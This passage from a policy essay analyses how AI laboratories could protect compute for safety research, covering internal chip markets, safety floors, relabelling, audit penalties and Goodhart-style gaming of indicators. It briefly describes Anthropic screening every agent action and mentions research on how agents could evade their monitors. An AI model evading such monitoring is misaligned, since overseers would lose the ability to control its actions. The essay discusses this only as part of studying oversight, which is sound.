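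For a safety team, the larger obstacle is measuring the value of its work. B's manager lost by exaggerating only because headquarters could see that B had earned 9. If a safety manager claims that an experiment is worth 15, headquarters will never be able to tell from the accounts whether it was worth 9, 15 or 100.

### When token bids stop being honest

A second-price auction doesn't require anyone to measure results, but bidders have to value what they pay with. A team that pays in dollars has less left for salaries or equipment. If teams instead pay in tokens that buy only compute and expire on Friday, a team with 10 tokens left that day will bid all 10 for a job it hardly cares about, and will beat a team with 6 tokens and an urgent job.

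According to Sivan and colleagues, Google partly deals with this by charging its business units real money for purchasing power in its current chip market. Unit heads could otherwise spend that money on staff. Individual teams don't pay, so they have less reason to economise.

If tokens carry over, they keep some value, but a team's bid then depends on its forecast of future prices. A team that expects each token to buy research worth 2 next month should bid at most 4 tokens today for a job worth 8. Another team with an identical job might expect a shortage next month, when each token would buy research worth only 1, and bid as many as 8. Teams can also gain by reducing their rivals' savings. In the earlier auction, the team that valued the block at 6 could bid 7, expecting to lose, and the winner would spend an extra token and have one fewer for the next auction.

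Hoarding currency is another problem. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions for shared research systems and recommends taxing saved currency. It reports that some users were unwilling or unable to accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the auction's designers let them buy immediately at a higher price.

Managers can undo the system by giving more tokens to teams that run out. A team that expects a top-up has no reason to bid carefully, and it will lobby for tokens as it used to lobby for chips. Sivan and colleagues present easy top-ups as an advantage because an administrator can help one team without deciding which other team loses compute, but some team still loses it. Suppose the capability teams in the earlier example receive another 45 tokens and spend them all. The price rises from 3 to 4.5, and the safety team's 6 tokens buy 1.3 units instead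 of 2. Safety research loses a third of its compute without any manager having to decide on the cut or explain it.

Bidding can still be useful when people do it imperfectly. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) paid online participants to bid credits in a scheme that differs from the 2023 scheduler of the same name. Whoever took the resource gave credits to whoever gave it up. Almost everyone did at least as well as under random allocation, even though their bids departed from the theoretical best. However, random allocation is an easy standard to beat, and the participants were strangers whose careers didn't depend on the outcome.

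### Google's two compute markets

Stokely, Winget and colleagues tested a market inside Google (*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, 2009). Engineering teams received "budget dollars" and traded long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. The system raised the price of anything in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. It set higher starting prices in crowded clusters to encourage teams to move.

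Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some teams paid much more to stay where they were, probably because moving their software would have been expensive, which a central planner might not have known.

Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the price paid fell from 0.92 percent to 0.09 percent. This suggests that teams had learned to predict prices, though they may not have been bidding their true values. They had also learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Google redesigned its budgeting process partly to discourage hoarding and overestimating. Stokely and colleagues rejected the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism because it takes too much computation and doesn't give everyone the same price.

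Google's current system, Quota Marketplace, is far larger. Sivan and colleagues report that it allocates several hundred thousand AI chips for training and recalculates prices roughly every minute. Company administrators give each business unit a market weight, which fixes its total purchasing power. The unit's administrators divide credits among teams, and software bids for the teams.

In a comparison of two large pools of the same chip, jobs occupied 93 percent of the marketplace pool and 75 percent of the conventional pool. Jobs that were only filling spare chips took up 5.67 percent of the marketplace pool and 33.5 percent of the conventional one. When a new type of chip appeared at a low price, users moved to it without an order from management. Google didn't assign teams to the pools at random, and its own staff wrote the paper, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Occupancy also doesn't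 measure how useful the work is.

To prevent sudden or excessive bidding, the system lets a team bid only an amount it could keep spending for two hours, and it caps the team's bids relative to its income. Other weaknesses remain, including that a unit can raise the value of its savings by issuing fewer credits. Each unit issues its own credits, and each credit is worth the unit's market weight divided by the number it issues. Suppose a unit with a weight of 100 issues 100 credits an hour, saves 500 of them, and then issues only 10 an hour. If old credits count the same as new ones, each saved credit is now worth 10 times as much, though the unit has done nothing useful.

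Sivan and colleagues also describe a job that would need every chip of one type in one place, but that its owner had programmed to fail immediately. The bid would push up everyone's prices but cost its owner almost nothing, because teams pay only for jobs that run. The researchers present both tricks as possibilities, not as things Google's staff have done.

The market hasn't ended arguments over chips at Google. The Los Angeles Times reported that researchers left the company over compute, although it isn't clear whether their chips went through the marketplace. Leaders still set the market weights. Google can also take chips out of the market at short notice to serve a surge of customers, so the market largely doesn't settle the trade-off between customers and research.

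### A floor with bidding above it

Token budgets reflect priorities that leaders have already chosen. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) models a market like Google's in which an outside process sets the budgets, and states that in companies these reflect "long-term strategic priorities and profit potential". A safety team has little profit potential, so it can expect few tokens. If it has 6 and a capability team has 84, it will lose any auction for a single block in which the capability team bids more than 6, even if the safety experiment is worth far more to the laboratory. A small team would also get few tokens if they were issued in proportion to staff.

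A floor would secure some compute for safety research before the bidding starts. In the model Deng and colleagues use, a unit can have its own supply, which it uses up before buying from the shared pool. Suppose the imaginary laboratory reserves 10 units of compute for safety research and 45 for customers, and opens the other 45 to bids. Capability teams hold 84 tokens and the safety team holds 6, so the price is 2 tokens and the safety team buys 3 units. The second column shows the results if capability teams then receive 45 more tokens. Without a floor, the 10 reserved units are also opened to bids.

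| Rule | Safety research's units | After the top-up |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding only | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Floor of 10, then bidding | 13 | 12 |

Bidding above the floor lets the safety team get more compute for an urgent experiment without going to the committee. Leaders can also use its bids to judge how much compute it needs, as long as they remember that the team may bid low because it has few tokens. Spending all its tokens every week while prices are high is reasonable evidence that the team could use more. If it stops bidding, it may have enough compute, or it may have given up on getting more.

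The laboratory should fix safety research's share of all tokens, not just the number it receives. Otherwise leaders could take away its 6 tokens on the grounds that it already has a floor, leaving it with only that floor. In a system like Google's, safety research should also be a unit with its own market weight. If it were one team within a research unit, every credit the unit issued to another team would make safety's credits worth less.

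Urgent safety tests should run on the reserved chips, because compute bought in Google's market isn't guaranteed and a change in price can interrupt a team's jobs. If the safety team has spare hours, it should lend them in return for hours later. Suppose it instead sells 4 hours in a quiet month at 2 tokens each. If the price has doubled by the time a new model needs testing, the 8 tokens it earned will buy back only 2 hours.

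A floor also gives the safety label a value in tokens. At a price of 2 tokens per unit, a capability team that gets 5 units of its work classified as safety research saves 10 tokens, and it saves more when chips are scarce.

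## Deciding what counts as safety work

Suppose the imaginary laboratory raises its floor for safety research from 5 units of compute to 10. The committee could meet the new floor by counting existing work as safety research, such as filtering dangerous questions out of the chatbot, instead of taking 5 more units from capability research or customer service.

A protected share for safety work encourages this kind of relabelling because the label shields a project from cuts. Team leaders who would otherwise have little reason to argue about the label will claim it whenever they plausibly can.

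This can happen without anyone lying. The head of the filter team believes, correctly, that her work makes the model safer. The head of safety may not object, since a department with 10 units looks more important than one with 5, and the researchers who lose out may not have been hired yet.

Ideally, the rule would count only work that the laboratory wouldn't have done otherwise. If customers already insist on a safety filter, counting it towards the required minimum of safety work adds nothing to safety. But nobody can observe what the laboratory would have done without the rule, so drafters usually have to specify which kinds of work count instead.

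### Work that serves both purposes

Safety work is hard to define by type because so much research serves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and doubts that a regulator could separate them, both because companies know more about their own projects and because the boundary is unclear.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves both safety and commercial purposes. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. One training run does both, so the safety part has no separate cost to count.

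Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model. A researcher who finds the internal signs of deception could build a detector for it. If she instead finds that a large part of the model does nothing useful, her colleagues could make the next model cheaper to run. She may not know which she will find when she requests compute.

Security has the same double character. Keeping thieves from copying a model protects the public from misuse and also protects the company's investment.

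Monitoring may be the most expensive case. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and in a month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Screening makes an accident less likely, but it also lets the company run 30,000 agents with some confidence, and those agents speed up the development of stronger models.

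On OpenAI's figures, the imaginary laboratory would need about 8 units to monitor 40 units of inference. If those 8 counted towards a floor of 10, only 2 would be left for safety research, which has 5 today. Raising the floor could therefore leave safety researchers worse off.

Safety tests can also measure capability. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score and checked whether safety test results closely followed it across many models. Results on many safety tests did, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A laboratory could therefore train a larger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But on WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models tended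 to look more dangerous.

Getting a model to repeat fewer falsehoods is an improvement, but it is a poor reason to protect compute for safety if capability research would have achieved it anyway. The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now old, and the correlations may have changed since. Later proposals reflect the same concern. For example, Dean and Larsen's 2026 method for disclosing compute use classes work with any positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also makes models safer.

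### Anthropic's 6 percent

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. The figure covers one week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the safety share was about 12 percent. Anthropic also measured how much AI research AI systems perform and how well it oversees its agents.

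The labels were rough. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and therefore called the figures conservative.

The counting rule can affect the reported amount of safety work more than anything the researchers do. Suppose the imaginary laboratory uses 2 of its 55 units of research compute for pure safety research, 3 for mainly safety research with some benefit to capability, 4 for research that serves both equally, and 46 for capability research.

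| What counts as safety | Units | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only work with no capability benefit, as Dean and Larsen propose | 2 | 3.6% |
| Work that is mainly about safety, with ties going to capability, as at Anthropic | 5 | 9.1% |
| The same, plus half of the evenly mixed work | 7 | 12.7% |
| Anything that also serves safety | 9 | 16.4% |

The highest figure is four and a half times the lowest, even though the projects and chips are the same. If a laboratory published its evenly mixed work as a separate line, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

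Anthropic's way of settling ties lowers its own figure, which is some evidence that the company wasn't trying to make itself look good. But no team's compute depended on the result. If Anthropic had promised 10 percent of its compute to safety, the people labelling the work would have had a reason to treat close cases differently. An estimate made without such a floor is therefore a poor guide to how the same method would work with one.

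A single week is also a small sample. If safety research uses 3.3 of 55 units of research compute, its share is 6 percent. When a training run adds 20 units to the total for a week, the share drops to 4.4 percent even though safety research uses the same amount.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists further limits that the company acknowledged. Compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Companies have no standard method for making such estimates, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

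Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams' and to have them monitor measurements like these. The one-week estimate could then become a series of estimates that outsiders have checked.

### Counting publications

Outsiders who can't see a company's workloads can count its publications instead. In an informal count of titles up to 2025, which a language model sorted by topic, the share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

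The count seems to have missed a separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment research. It also compared blog posts from two companies with Google DeepMind's long index of papers, which includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to the company's main models. A better count could fix both problems.

Laboratories publish much of their safety research but rarely reveal how they make their best models more capable, so their publications can overstate how much of their research is about safety. Suppose a laboratory finishes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 16 of the safety projects and 8 of the capability projects. Safety makes up two thirds of its publications but a fifth of its projects. If the laboratory then starts writing more about its products, safety's share of its publications will fall even though the research hasn't changed.

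Publications are also almost useless for estimating compute, since one paper may need an afternoon on a single chip and another a month on thousands. They can still show which safety topics a company works on, and a long gap in publications on one of those topics is a good reason to ask questions. Publication counts would be a terrible measure for an allocation rule, because a team could double its count by splitting each paper in two.

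### Lists and panels

A rule could count only the activities on a closed list, such as testing for dangerous abilities and studying deception and interpretability. Teams would know in advance which work counts, an auditor could apply the list with little effort, and nobody could lobby for an exception.

Research changes faster than a list of what counts as safety work. A list written a few years ago might have included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would now let in a good deal of ordinary product training. It might have left out monitoring thousands of agents, because no company had that many. Team leaders will also learn which words the list uses and put them in their proposals. A safety researcher whose good idea isn't on the list has to look for compute elsewhere.

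A list of exclusions may last longer. The imaginary laboratory could refuse credit for training any model it intends to release and for anything it needs to serve customers. Dean and Larsen similarly list the core capability activities, which are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running models internally to support any of these. They admit that many edge cases remain, but think the exact definition isn't very important as long as nobody can use the non-capability category to make large gains in capability.

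An independent panel can judge a project by what it does, whatever its title. It can recognise a new kind of safety research without waiting for someone to revise a list, and it can reject a capability project that is described as safety work. Under Dean and Larsen's method, the panel could examine company logs that record each research workload's owner, hardware, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or agents the workload started. AI systems and people would share the work of classifying the logs.

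However, a panel brings back some of the lobbying that the rule was meant to prevent, and much then depends on who appoints it.

Even a panel with good access may be unable to explain its rulings in public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it assessed how much AI speeds up research, not what counts as safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also noted that much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, so a second panel with the same access might have reached a different view.

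Classification will also contain errors. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit them to about 6 percent, even if a company were under heavy pressure to cheat. That is accurate enough for their main purpose, which is verifying a slowdown. In one pair of example disclosures, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and an error of 6 percentage points would hardly obscure the drop. But another of their examples gives research without significant capability effects only 4 percent of compute. If the error is measured against all compute, it could be larger than the whole safety budget, so the method may be unable to verify a small safety floor.

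### Discounting and publishing

Part of the difficulty comes from having to answer yes or no. If a project of 4 units counts in full when it is 51 percent safety work and not at all when it is 49 percent, two percentage points decide the fate of all 4 units. The laboratory could instead discount each project by its spillover:

credit = compute used × (1 − share of the work that benefits capability).

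The project then earns 2.04 units of credit in the first case and 1.96 in the second, so a dispute over two points changes the credit by only 0.08 units. To reach a floor of 10 units with projects that are half safety work, the laboratory would have to run 20 units of them.

The AI Futures Project considers a related scheme competitive with the one it prefers. Under this scheme, outside auditors would check that a company uses the protected compute for safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain by building any capability discoveries into its best models, and the floor would change with those gains. Measuring this spillover is also useful because, in Gan's model, it makes committing early to a constant share a disadvantage.

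The estimate is hard to make, though, because it may take years to learn what a discovery was worth. The company also has an incentive to call its discoveries minor. If it persuades the auditors that a pure capability project of 4 units is only 30 percent capability work, it receives credit for 2.8 units of safety work. The discount can also penalise good research. A method that makes models more honest and more reliable loses credit for the added reliability, while a project that discovers nothing earns full credit because it has no spillover.

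The AI Futures Project's preferred remedy would require a company to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the protected compute, to discourage it from passing off capability research as safety work. Regulators could approve exceptions in advance, for example for code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure that any capability progress was published. The company could also meet its compute requirement by donating compute to independent safety organisations.

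Suppose a capability team at the imaginary laboratory disguises 1 unit of its work as safety research. If the results stay secret, they are worth 1 to the company. If the company has to publish them, its rivals get them too, and their value to the company might fall to 0.2. The company would then do better to run its capability research outside the safety budget. An auditor mostly has to check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

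The remaining 0.2 could be a problem. The company sees its results before anyone else, and they probably suit its own systems best. If real safety research adds only 0.1 to its profits, disguised capability research is still more profitable. A short deadline for publishing would reduce the company's head start.

The AI Futures Project itself raises a more serious objection, that openness can make safety research less relevant. A company won't want to use its most valuable code in an experiment if the code will become public. Its safety researchers may then have to study older models and simplified training methods, and could miss problems that appear only in the newest systems. Allowing more redactions makes the research more realistic but gives the company more places to hide capability work. The group is unsure how much redaction to allow.

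A publication requirement also does little to prevent harmless relabelling. The chatbot's filter team could publish all its work without revealing anything valuable, and the company could still use that work to meet the floor even though it would have done it anyway. The requirement therefore works better alongside a list of exclusions. Some safety research would also be risky to publish, such as a study of how agents could evade their monitors.

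### How many hours to check

Auditors can't examine every job, so they need a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable even though they miss most of it. Suppose they check a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the protected hours. When they find a mislabelled hour, the team that claimed the label has to give it back to safety research, plus a penalty of *k* more hours from its own compute. Each mislabelled hour gains the team 1 hour and costs it 1 + *k* hours with probability *p*, so its expected gain is

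1 − *p*(1 + *k*).

Relabelling stops being profitable when *p*(1 + *k*) is at least 1.

| Share of hours checked | Penalty needed for each mislabelled hour found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 hours |
| 10% | 9 hours |
| 20% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 100% | none |

Taking back the mislabelled hours that auditors find is not enough to deter mislabelling unless they check everything. If auditors check 5 percent of hours and impose no further penalty, a team keeps 95 percent of the hours it mislabels.

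A penalty of 19 hours for every mislabelled hour found sounds harsh, but it can be equivalent to ordinary extrapolation from a sample. Suppose a team has mislabelled 100 of its 1,000 protected hours. Auditors who check 50 hours will find about 5 mislabelled ones. Taking back those 5 and deducting 19 more for each comes to 100 hours, the same as applying the sample's 10 percent error rate to all 1,000 hours. Describing the penalty that way may make it easier for a laboratory to accept.

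Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 projects outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If disguised capability work uses 5 percent of the compute outside that category, a sample of 30 has about a 79 percent chance of including some of it. At 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent. A sample of this size is likely to expose widespread relabelling but gives only a rough estimate of its extent.

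All of this assumes that auditors recognise a mislabelled hour when they see one. With mixed work they often won't. If they rule against only a fraction *q* of the mislabelled hours they check, the condition becomes

*pq*(1 + *k*) ≥ 1.

When *q* is one half and auditors check 5 percent of hours, the penalty has to rise from 19 hours to 39.

Higher penalties also fall on honest teams when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors wrongly reject a fraction *f* of the real safety work they check. A team then loses an average of *pf*(1 + *k*) hours for every honest hour. If the penalty is just large enough to deter cheating, this simplifies to *f*/*q*. With *f* at 10 percent and *q* at 50 percent, the team loses 0.2 hours for every honest hour.

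Neither *p* nor *k* appears in that last expression, so the laboratory can't solve the problem by checking more hours or by changing the penalty to match. It has to classify work more accurately. If auditors are as likely to penalise real safety research as disguised capability research, a penalty large enough to deter cheating would take as much compute from an honest team as it had used. Long before that point, researchers would avoid any project that an auditor might question, including some of the most useful safety research.

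The laboratory could reduce this harm by letting teams ask for a ruling before they start. A team that had described its project truthfully would then face no penalty if an auditor later changed the classification. The large penalties would apply only to false descriptions, which are easier to prove than a project's purpose. Dean and Larsen warn that companies can misclassify capability work without explicit deception. Those cases would escape the penalty, though the laboratory would still have to return the hours.

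### Three protected shares in public budgets

Governments have protected shares of spending for much longer than AI laboratories have, and their auditors have left a better record.

US law requires federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a percentage for small businesses. In fiscal years 2006 to 2011, the main programme's minimum was 2.5 percent of an agency's "extramural" research budget, which is broadly the money it pays others to do research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) that 8 of the 11 participating agencies hadn't consistently met the requirement in those years.

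The base was also hard to check. The auditors calculated that using total research budgets as the base would raise the required amounts. Agencies had to list every programme they excluded and explain why, but the auditors found that they hadn't done this as required. Without the required list, outsiders couldn't tell whether an agency had missed its target or met it by shrinking the base. A laboratory with a safety floor should therefore publish what it excludes from the base and how many chip-hours each exclusion removes.

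The definition of foreign aid is itself a problem. Rules agreed by the main donor countries let a government count some of the cost of supporting refugees at home as foreign aid during the refugees' first twelve months in the country. They allow this on the grounds that helping refugees is humanitarian wherever they are.

In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers within the United Kingdom took up about £3.7 billion of the country's £12.8 billion aid budget, or 29 percent, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statistics on International Development*. A year earlier it had been about £1.1 billion out of £11.4 billion. Total aid therefore rose by £1.4 billion, while aid for everything else fell from about £10.4 billion to £9.1 billion. Anyone checking only the government's target of spending 0.5 percent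 of national income on aid would have missed that fall.

The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the country's aid watchdog, warned in *UK aid to refugees in the UK* (2023) that the arrangement also gave the interior ministry little reason to control costs that it could charge to the aid budget. Similarly, if the chatbot's filters counted towards the imaginary laboratory's safety share, its product teams would have no reason to make them run on fewer chips. A surge in customers would then automatically take compute away from safety research. A cap on how much of the share any one activity can use would limit the damage.

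England's Mental Health Investment Standard has stronger checks. NHS England requires each local health board to increase its mental health spending by at least the same percentage as its overall funding. The standard has a closed list of spending that counts, which excludes services for dementia and learning disabilities. Each board publishes a statement of whether it complied, and an outside auditor reviews it. The list and the audit make it harder for a board to count spending on related services as mental health spending.

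The auditors check whether spending belongs in the category, but not whether it helps patients. The standard protects mental health spending only relative to each board's own funding. The government's plans for 2025–26 kept the standard but implied that mental health's share of NHS spending would fall slightly, from 8.78 percent to 8.71 percent, because other NHS spending was growing faster.

An AI laboratory could see a much larger fall under a similar rule. Suppose safety research must grow as fast as research compute, and auditors confirm that every hour counted as safety research qualifies. If research compute doubles from 55 units to 110, and the safety research within it doubles from 5 units to 10, the laboratory complies. But if the compute used to serve customers grows from 45 units to 180 over the same period, safety's share of all compute falls from 5 percent to 3.4 percent.

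## How strongly a formula should respond to an indicator

Unlike a floor, a formula can raise safety research's share when a model does worse on safety tests. The imaginary laboratory's earlier formula added one unit of compute for every 4 percentage points of failures. Adding one for every 2 points would double the formula's response to real danger, but it would also double what staff could gain by distorting the test.

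Economists have studied this choice in pay, lending and school admissions. They find that a planner should usually give a gameable indicator some weight, but less than the data seem to justify.

### What Goodhart's law claims

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Frankel and Kartik (2022) quote him in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* and note that people often rephrase this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

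The popular version of Goodhart's law is stronger than the original. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities that held while nobody was using it for control. Suppose the laboratory looks back over two years and finds that models with a failure rate 4 points higher needed one more unit of safety research. No team's compute depended on the failure rate in those years. Once it does, staff have a reason to push the rate up or down, and the old relationship no longer holds. The failure rate may still be informative, depending on who can change it and how easily.

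### Useful work that the formula doesn't count

A formula can do harm even when nobody falsifies anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested.

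If the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both kinds of work, the best reward for an extra unit of measured work in this model is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*,

where *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work.

Suppose a safety team fixes known test failures, which the formula counts, and searches for unknown dangers, which it can't count. A fix is worth 1 and a unit of searching is worth 2. If each extra fix displaces a quarter of a unit of searching, the best reward per fix is 0.5. If it displaces half a unit, the best reward is zero, even though fixes are useful and the laboratory counts them perfectly.

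Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Any reward for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, fixed pay is best. This result assumes that people will do some work without a reward, which seems reasonable for safety researchers who chose the field because they care about it. Prendergast (1999) predicts more broadly that employers will typically not use explicit pay formulas for complex jobs.

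One remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the rest to another. The laboratory could have one team fix known failures, with compute that varies with an indicator, and another team search for new dangers, with a fixed share of compute.

An accurate indicator can also direct effort to the wrong part of a single task. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than the employer's objective. These contracts generally fail to produce the best result even when the worker doesn't mind risk, and the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

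For example, suppose a safety team earns a reward *w* for each point it adds to a test score. In half of all weeks it finds serious faults, and an hour spent on them is worth 2 to the laboratory and adds 1 point. In the other weeks it finds only trivial faults, and an hour is worth nothing but adds 2 points. Only the team can tell the weeks apart. If *e* hours of effort cost *e*²/2, the team works *w* hours in a serious week and 2*w* in a trivial one. The average weekly benefit, after the cost of effort, is

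*w* − 1.25*w*².

The best reward is 0.4, which yields a benefit of 0.2 a week. A reward of 1 yields −0.25, which is worse than no reward, because the score, though correct every week, rises fastest in the weeks when the work matters least. If the laboratory could tell the weeks apart, it could get 1.0.

### A model of one gameable indicator

Frankel and Kartik study a different loss, which arises because some people are better at gaming than others. Suppose ten research teams share 50 units of compute. Each team has a true need *n*, the amount it ought to get, which the compute committee can't observe. The committee sees an indicator *x*, such as the number of unexplained model failures that the team has waiting to investigate. A team can inflate its indicator by an amount *g*, so

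*x* = *n* + *g*.

The formula gives a team with indicator value *x* a share of *bx* + *c*. The weight *b* determines how strongly the share responds to the indicator, and the constant *c* is the same for every team.

Inflating the indicator by *g* costs the team *g*²/(2*a*), where *a* is its gaming ability. The team gains *bg* in compute, so it chooses *g* to maximise

*bg* − *g*²/(2*a*).

At the margin, each unit of inflation brings the team *b* and costs it *g*/*a*, so the team stops when *g* = *ab*. Teams therefore inflate more when they are better at it (higher *a*) and when the formula responds more strongly (higher *b*).

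The share is therefore *b*(*n* + *ab*) + *c*. Subtracting the true need leaves an error of

*b*²*a* − (1 − *b*)*n* + *c*.

Suppose that need averages 5 units and gaming ability averages 3, that the two are independent, and that each has a variance of 1. The committee sets *c* so that the average error is zero. The remaining error comes from differences between teams. Differences in need contribute (1 − *b*)² to its variance, and differences in gaming ability contribute *b*⁴, so

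expected squared error = (1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

A low weight ignores real differences in need, while a high weight rewards skill at gaming. A fixed share (*b* = 0) and a full response (*b* = 1) both have an error of 1.00. The best weight satisfies

−2(1 − *b*) + 4*b*³ = 0,

which gives about 0.59 and an error of 0.29. The formula is then roughly 1 + 0.59*x*.

Suppose two teams both need 5 units, but one has a gaming ability of 2 and the other has 4. Under a full response, they get 4 and 6 units. With a weight of 0.59, they get about 4.65 and 5.35. However, a team that needs 6 units and has average gaming ability would get 6 under a full response but only 5.6 at the lower weight.

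### Why the committee should ignore its own data

Suppose the committee starts with a full response, because need and the indicator moved together one for one before the formula existed. Teams begin to game. If the committee then estimates the relationship again, the weight that best fits the new data is

1/(1 + *b*²),

or 0.5 when *b* is 1. This is Goodhart's law in miniature, with a relationship that halves without disappearing. If the committee adopts 0.5, teams game less and the best fit rises to 0.8. Further revisions take it to 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at about 0.68. The error there is 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.29 that the committee could have had by committing to 0.59.

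The error has two parts. Gaming blurs the information in the indicator, and the committee may also give that information the wrong weight.

| Weight | Error from blurred information | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed share) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (repeated revision) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (full response) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

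At a weight of 0.68, the committee makes the best possible use of its information. Lowering the weight slightly would lose very little of that benefit and would immediately reduce gaming, so the committee does better with a weight below 0.68.

Once teams have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the best fit to their data is 0.74, so leaders will be tempted to raise the weight. Raising it to 0.74 without warning would reduce the error from 0.29 to 0.26 for one quarter, but the error would rise to 0.37 after teams adapted. Commitment helps by keeping the weight below the value that then looks best.

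In this example, commitment adds only a modest gain, because any moderate weight achieves most of the improvement over a fixed share. The best weight depends much more on how widely gaming ability varies.

| Standard deviation of gaming ability | Best committed weight and its error | Weight after repeated revision and its error | Error under full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77, error 0.14 | 0.85, error 0.15 | 0.25 |
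| 1 | 0.59, error 0.29 | 0.68, error 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33, error 0.56 | 0.40, error 0.60 | 9.00 |

When gaming ability varies a lot, responding fully to an indicator can be nine times as bad as ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik also show that when need and gaming ability are independent, the best committed weight is at least 79 percent of the weight that repeated revision reaches. A committee that has revised its formula until the weight settled could therefore reduce that weight by 10 or 20 percent and probably be close to the best value.

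Using an indicator in a budget formula can also make it less useful to others who rely on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found that stronger incentives make people's actions more informative about their ability to game the system and less informative about what they would have done without the incentives. Letting more observers see an action can therefore leave existing observers less well informed. If the laboratory uses a safety test to decide whether to release a model, it should hesitate before also using that test to divide compute, because staff trying only to protect their budgets could distort the release decision.

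### When every team games equally well

Suppose every team has a gaming ability of 3. Under a full response, each team inflates its indicator by 3, and the committee subtracts 3 from every reading. Each team then gets exactly what it needs, because equal gaming changes only the constant in the formula.

Each of the ten teams still wastes effort equivalent to 1.5 units of compute on inflating its reading, or 15 units in total. No team has reason to stop on its own, because the committee would still subtract 3 from its reading and the team would lose 3 units of compute.

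If the laboratory considers a unit of wasted effort as bad as a unit of squared error, the best weight falls from 1 to 0.4. In the main example, where gaming ability varies, it falls from 0.59 to 0.36. A planner who cares only about accurate shares will therefore make the formula respond too strongly to the indicator.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

In the model, any increase in the indicator above its natural level is pure waste. But if a team raises its count of unexplained failures by testing an AI model more thoroughly, some of that work is valuable. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result could reverse when the planner wants people to raise the indicator. It can also reverse if gaming ability is useful in itself, for example because people who are good at making tests harder are also good at finding real dangers. In the main example, the result reverses if gaming ability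 accounts for more than about 38 percent of what the committee wants to match.

Need and gaming ability may also be related. If the teams that need the least compute are the best at gaming, with a correlation of −0.5, the error under the best weight rises from 0.29 to 0.43. If the correlation is +0.5, the error falls to 0.15. The best weight barely changes, at 0.56 and 0.61 respectively. Frankel and Kartik also find extreme cases with strong negative correlation in which repeated revision does little better than a fixed share, while the best commitment is almost perfect.

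Safety and capability staff may also push the same failure rate in opposite directions. If both sides have the same average gaming ability, their efforts cancel on average, but the uncertainty about each side's ability adds up. With independent abilities that each have a variance of 1, the expected squared error becomes

(1 − *b*)² + 2*b*⁴.

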